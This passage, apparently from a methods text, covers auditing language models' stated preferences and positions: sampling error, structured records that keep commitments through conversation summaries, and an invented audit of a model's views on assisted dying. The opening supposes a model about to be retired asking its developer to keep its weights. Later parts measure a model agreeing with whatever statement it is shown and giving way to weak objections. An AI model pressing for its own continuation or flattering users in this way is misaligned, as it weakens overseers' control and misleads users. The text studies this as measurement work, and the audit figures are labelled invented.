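Sampling error matters especially when recording a model's preferences, because an interview feels more complete than a single survey answer. For example, a developer about to retire a model might ask what it would like to happen, and the model might ask the company to keep its weights. One such request in one interview is consistent with the model making it in anywhere from 21 to 100 per cent of such interviews, so the developer should repeat the interview many times before recording this as the model's preference.

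The audit should also have some interviewers suggest deleting the weights, to check whether the system tends to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes. A harder test would be to have the system choose, for example, between keeping the weights and spending the money on help for users who miss the model. Following Smolin and Wilder's method, the audit could ask for such choices in several forms to see whether one preference ordering predicts them all.

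The wording of the request also needs care. If the model says "I would like to continue", the "I" could refer to the weights, the persona or the conversation that is about to end, and the company would have to do something different in each case. The interviewer can ask which one the model means, but the answer may also vary between interviews.

### Notes that a model keeps

Some assistants save notes between conversations, or replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. These notes and summaries consist of separate sentences, unlike anything in the weights, but a model usually writes them, and a model has to interpret them later.

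*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) gives the example of a user planning four days in Lisbon. She wants walkable neighbourhoods and bookshops, and she rules out a rental car, heavy nightlife and hotels far from the centre. An ordinary summary keeps the bookshops and the budget but drops all three things she ruled out. The next itinerary may then put her in a distant hotel, and nothing in the assistant's context will show that this is a mistake.

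In one proposal, a "commitment" is anything in a conversation that could make a later reply wrong if it were lost, including the user's own wishes. This is broader than argument theorists' use of the term. Each commitment would be stored as a record with fields for its type, subject, predicate, value, strength ("must" or "should") and scope, together with the passage it came from. For example, "No external libraries" and "don't use libs" both become a record whose subject is external libraries, whose predicate is "allowed" and whose value is "false".

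Two records concern the same matter if their type, subject, predicate and scope match. They are equivalent if their values also match, and they conflict if the values are incompatible. A commitment store lacks such a rule for deciding whether two commitments are the same. Applying the rule still requires a dictionary of synonyms or another model to match "libs" with "external libraries".

The rule can miss contradictions between positions with different scopes. Suppose an audit records the positions that assisted dying should be legal for all adults and that it should not be legal for healthy adults. Because their scopes differ, the program treats them as separate matters and finds no conflict. The program doesn't compare strength either, so a "must" that has been softened to "should" in a summary still counts as equivalent. Yet Trukhina and Vashkelis themselves list weakening as a summarization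 error, along with omission, altered values, lost negations, wrong scope, the return of rejected options, invented requirements and the loss of safety limits.

In a small test on five cases, free prose cut the length by 68 per cent on average but kept only 61 per cent of the important items. Carefully structured prose kept all of them and cut the length by 24 per cent, about the same as the notation that Trukhina and Vashkelis designed. Because they wrote the summaries and chose the items to look for, they say that the perfect scores aren't independent evidence. They recommend testing a summary by giving it alone to a model that hasn't seen the original and asking the model to reconstruct the items.

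A list of past claims also needs to show which ones still stand. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each turn of a conversation into operations such as observing, hypothesising and revising. A conventional program then records who has publicly committed to what, whether each claim is active or abandoned, and which other claims it rests on. In one example, Alice chooses a software design based on three assumptions. When one turns out to be false, the program flags her choice but not an unrelated decision about access.

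Flagging a conclusion when a reason for it is withdrawn goes further than Prakken's rule for retraction, which deletes one item and leaves everything built on it. But if the record lists two reasons for one conclusion, the program flags the conclusion when either is withdrawn. If a model gave respect for patients' choices and concern about pain as its reasons for supporting assisted dying, it could withdraw the point about pain and still have a good reason for its view.

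The program made five models more accurate on questions about facts that had changed during a long text. Their accuracy rose from 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98 when the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from ordinary text, the program still outperformed a system that only searched the text. He and colleagues also prove that the program finds exactly the claims that depend on a withdrawn one, but the proof covers only what the record contains.

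### A record for the six outputs

An audit report is also a summary, and it can omit a condition or a negation as easily as an assistant's notes can. The form below is one proposed way to avoid this. It is filled in for the invented case of the six outputs on assisted dying, and all its figures are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The law in England should let adults with a terminal illness choose an assisted death. |
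| Criterion | An output endorses the content if every law that would satisfy the output would also satisfy the content. The auditor published this before sampling. |
| Judge | Two language models from different developers, with their full prompts. A person read every disagreement and fifty random agreements. |
| Model version | Name, release date, randomness setting, and whether hidden reasoning was on. |
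| System prompt | The full text that the operator uses. No memory between conversations. |
| Persona | The default assistant. Roles that users request get their own entries. |
| Endorsement rate | 14 of 20 in favour, 6 against, no refusals: 70 per cent (48–85). |
| Contexts tested | The six in the next table. |
| Answers that users received | A and C, with dates and transcripts. |
| What counts as withdrawal | In a conversation, an output that denies the content or says the model no longer supports it. A hedge, a refusal or a new role does not count. |

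The auditor records the answers that users received, and may have relied on, separately from the auditor's own samples. The auditor then takes twenty samples in each of the six contexts.

| Context | Output | Endorse the content | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question in English | A | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Agree-or-disagree form | B | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Plain question in German | C | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
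| Hospice chaplain | D | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| After A and the user's objection | E | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Ranking of four bills | F | Not applicable | Not applicable |

When she puts the opposite statement on the form, that assisted dying should remain illegal, the model agrees in 15 of 20 samples. She notes that it tends to agree with whatever statement is on the form, so she leaves B out of any claim about its position, even though B had looked like the firmest support.

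The German rate is lower than the English one, but with twenty samples in each language the gap could be due to chance. She has already replaced *Sterbehilfe* with a phrase that excludes turning off life support, and specified that the question is about English law. Next she will take two hundred samples in each language.

In D, the model opposes legalisation in most samples when playing the chaplain. When the auditor tells it to drop the role and asks again, it supports legalisation in 13 of 20 samples, close to its usual rate. She therefore attributes the opposition in D to the role and does not record it as a change of mind.

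For E she runs two comparisons. After a polite request to restate its view, the model keeps to A in 18 of 20 samples, so the objection made a difference. But after a poor argument of the same length, it keeps to A in 9 of 20, about as many as after the real objection. She records that the model withdrew A in that conversation and that it gives way to both good and poor objections. The withdrawal doesn't change the recorded rate for new conversations, which holds until the developer changes the model or the operator changes the system prompt. She then has to sample again.

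F gets no rate, because a ranking isn't a statement of what the law should be. The model put the legalising bill last in 16 of 20 samples. When she rewrote the bill more clearly without changing what it would do, the model put it last in only 4. The drafting seems to explain most of F, so F isn't evidence that the model opposes assisted dying.

A newspaper could accurately report that this version of the assistant supported assisted dying for terminally ill adults in 14 of 20 tests run in new English conversations. If an editor shortens this to "the chatbot backs assisted dying", the headline omits the restriction to terminally ill adults and the six tests in which the assistant did not support assisted dying for them.
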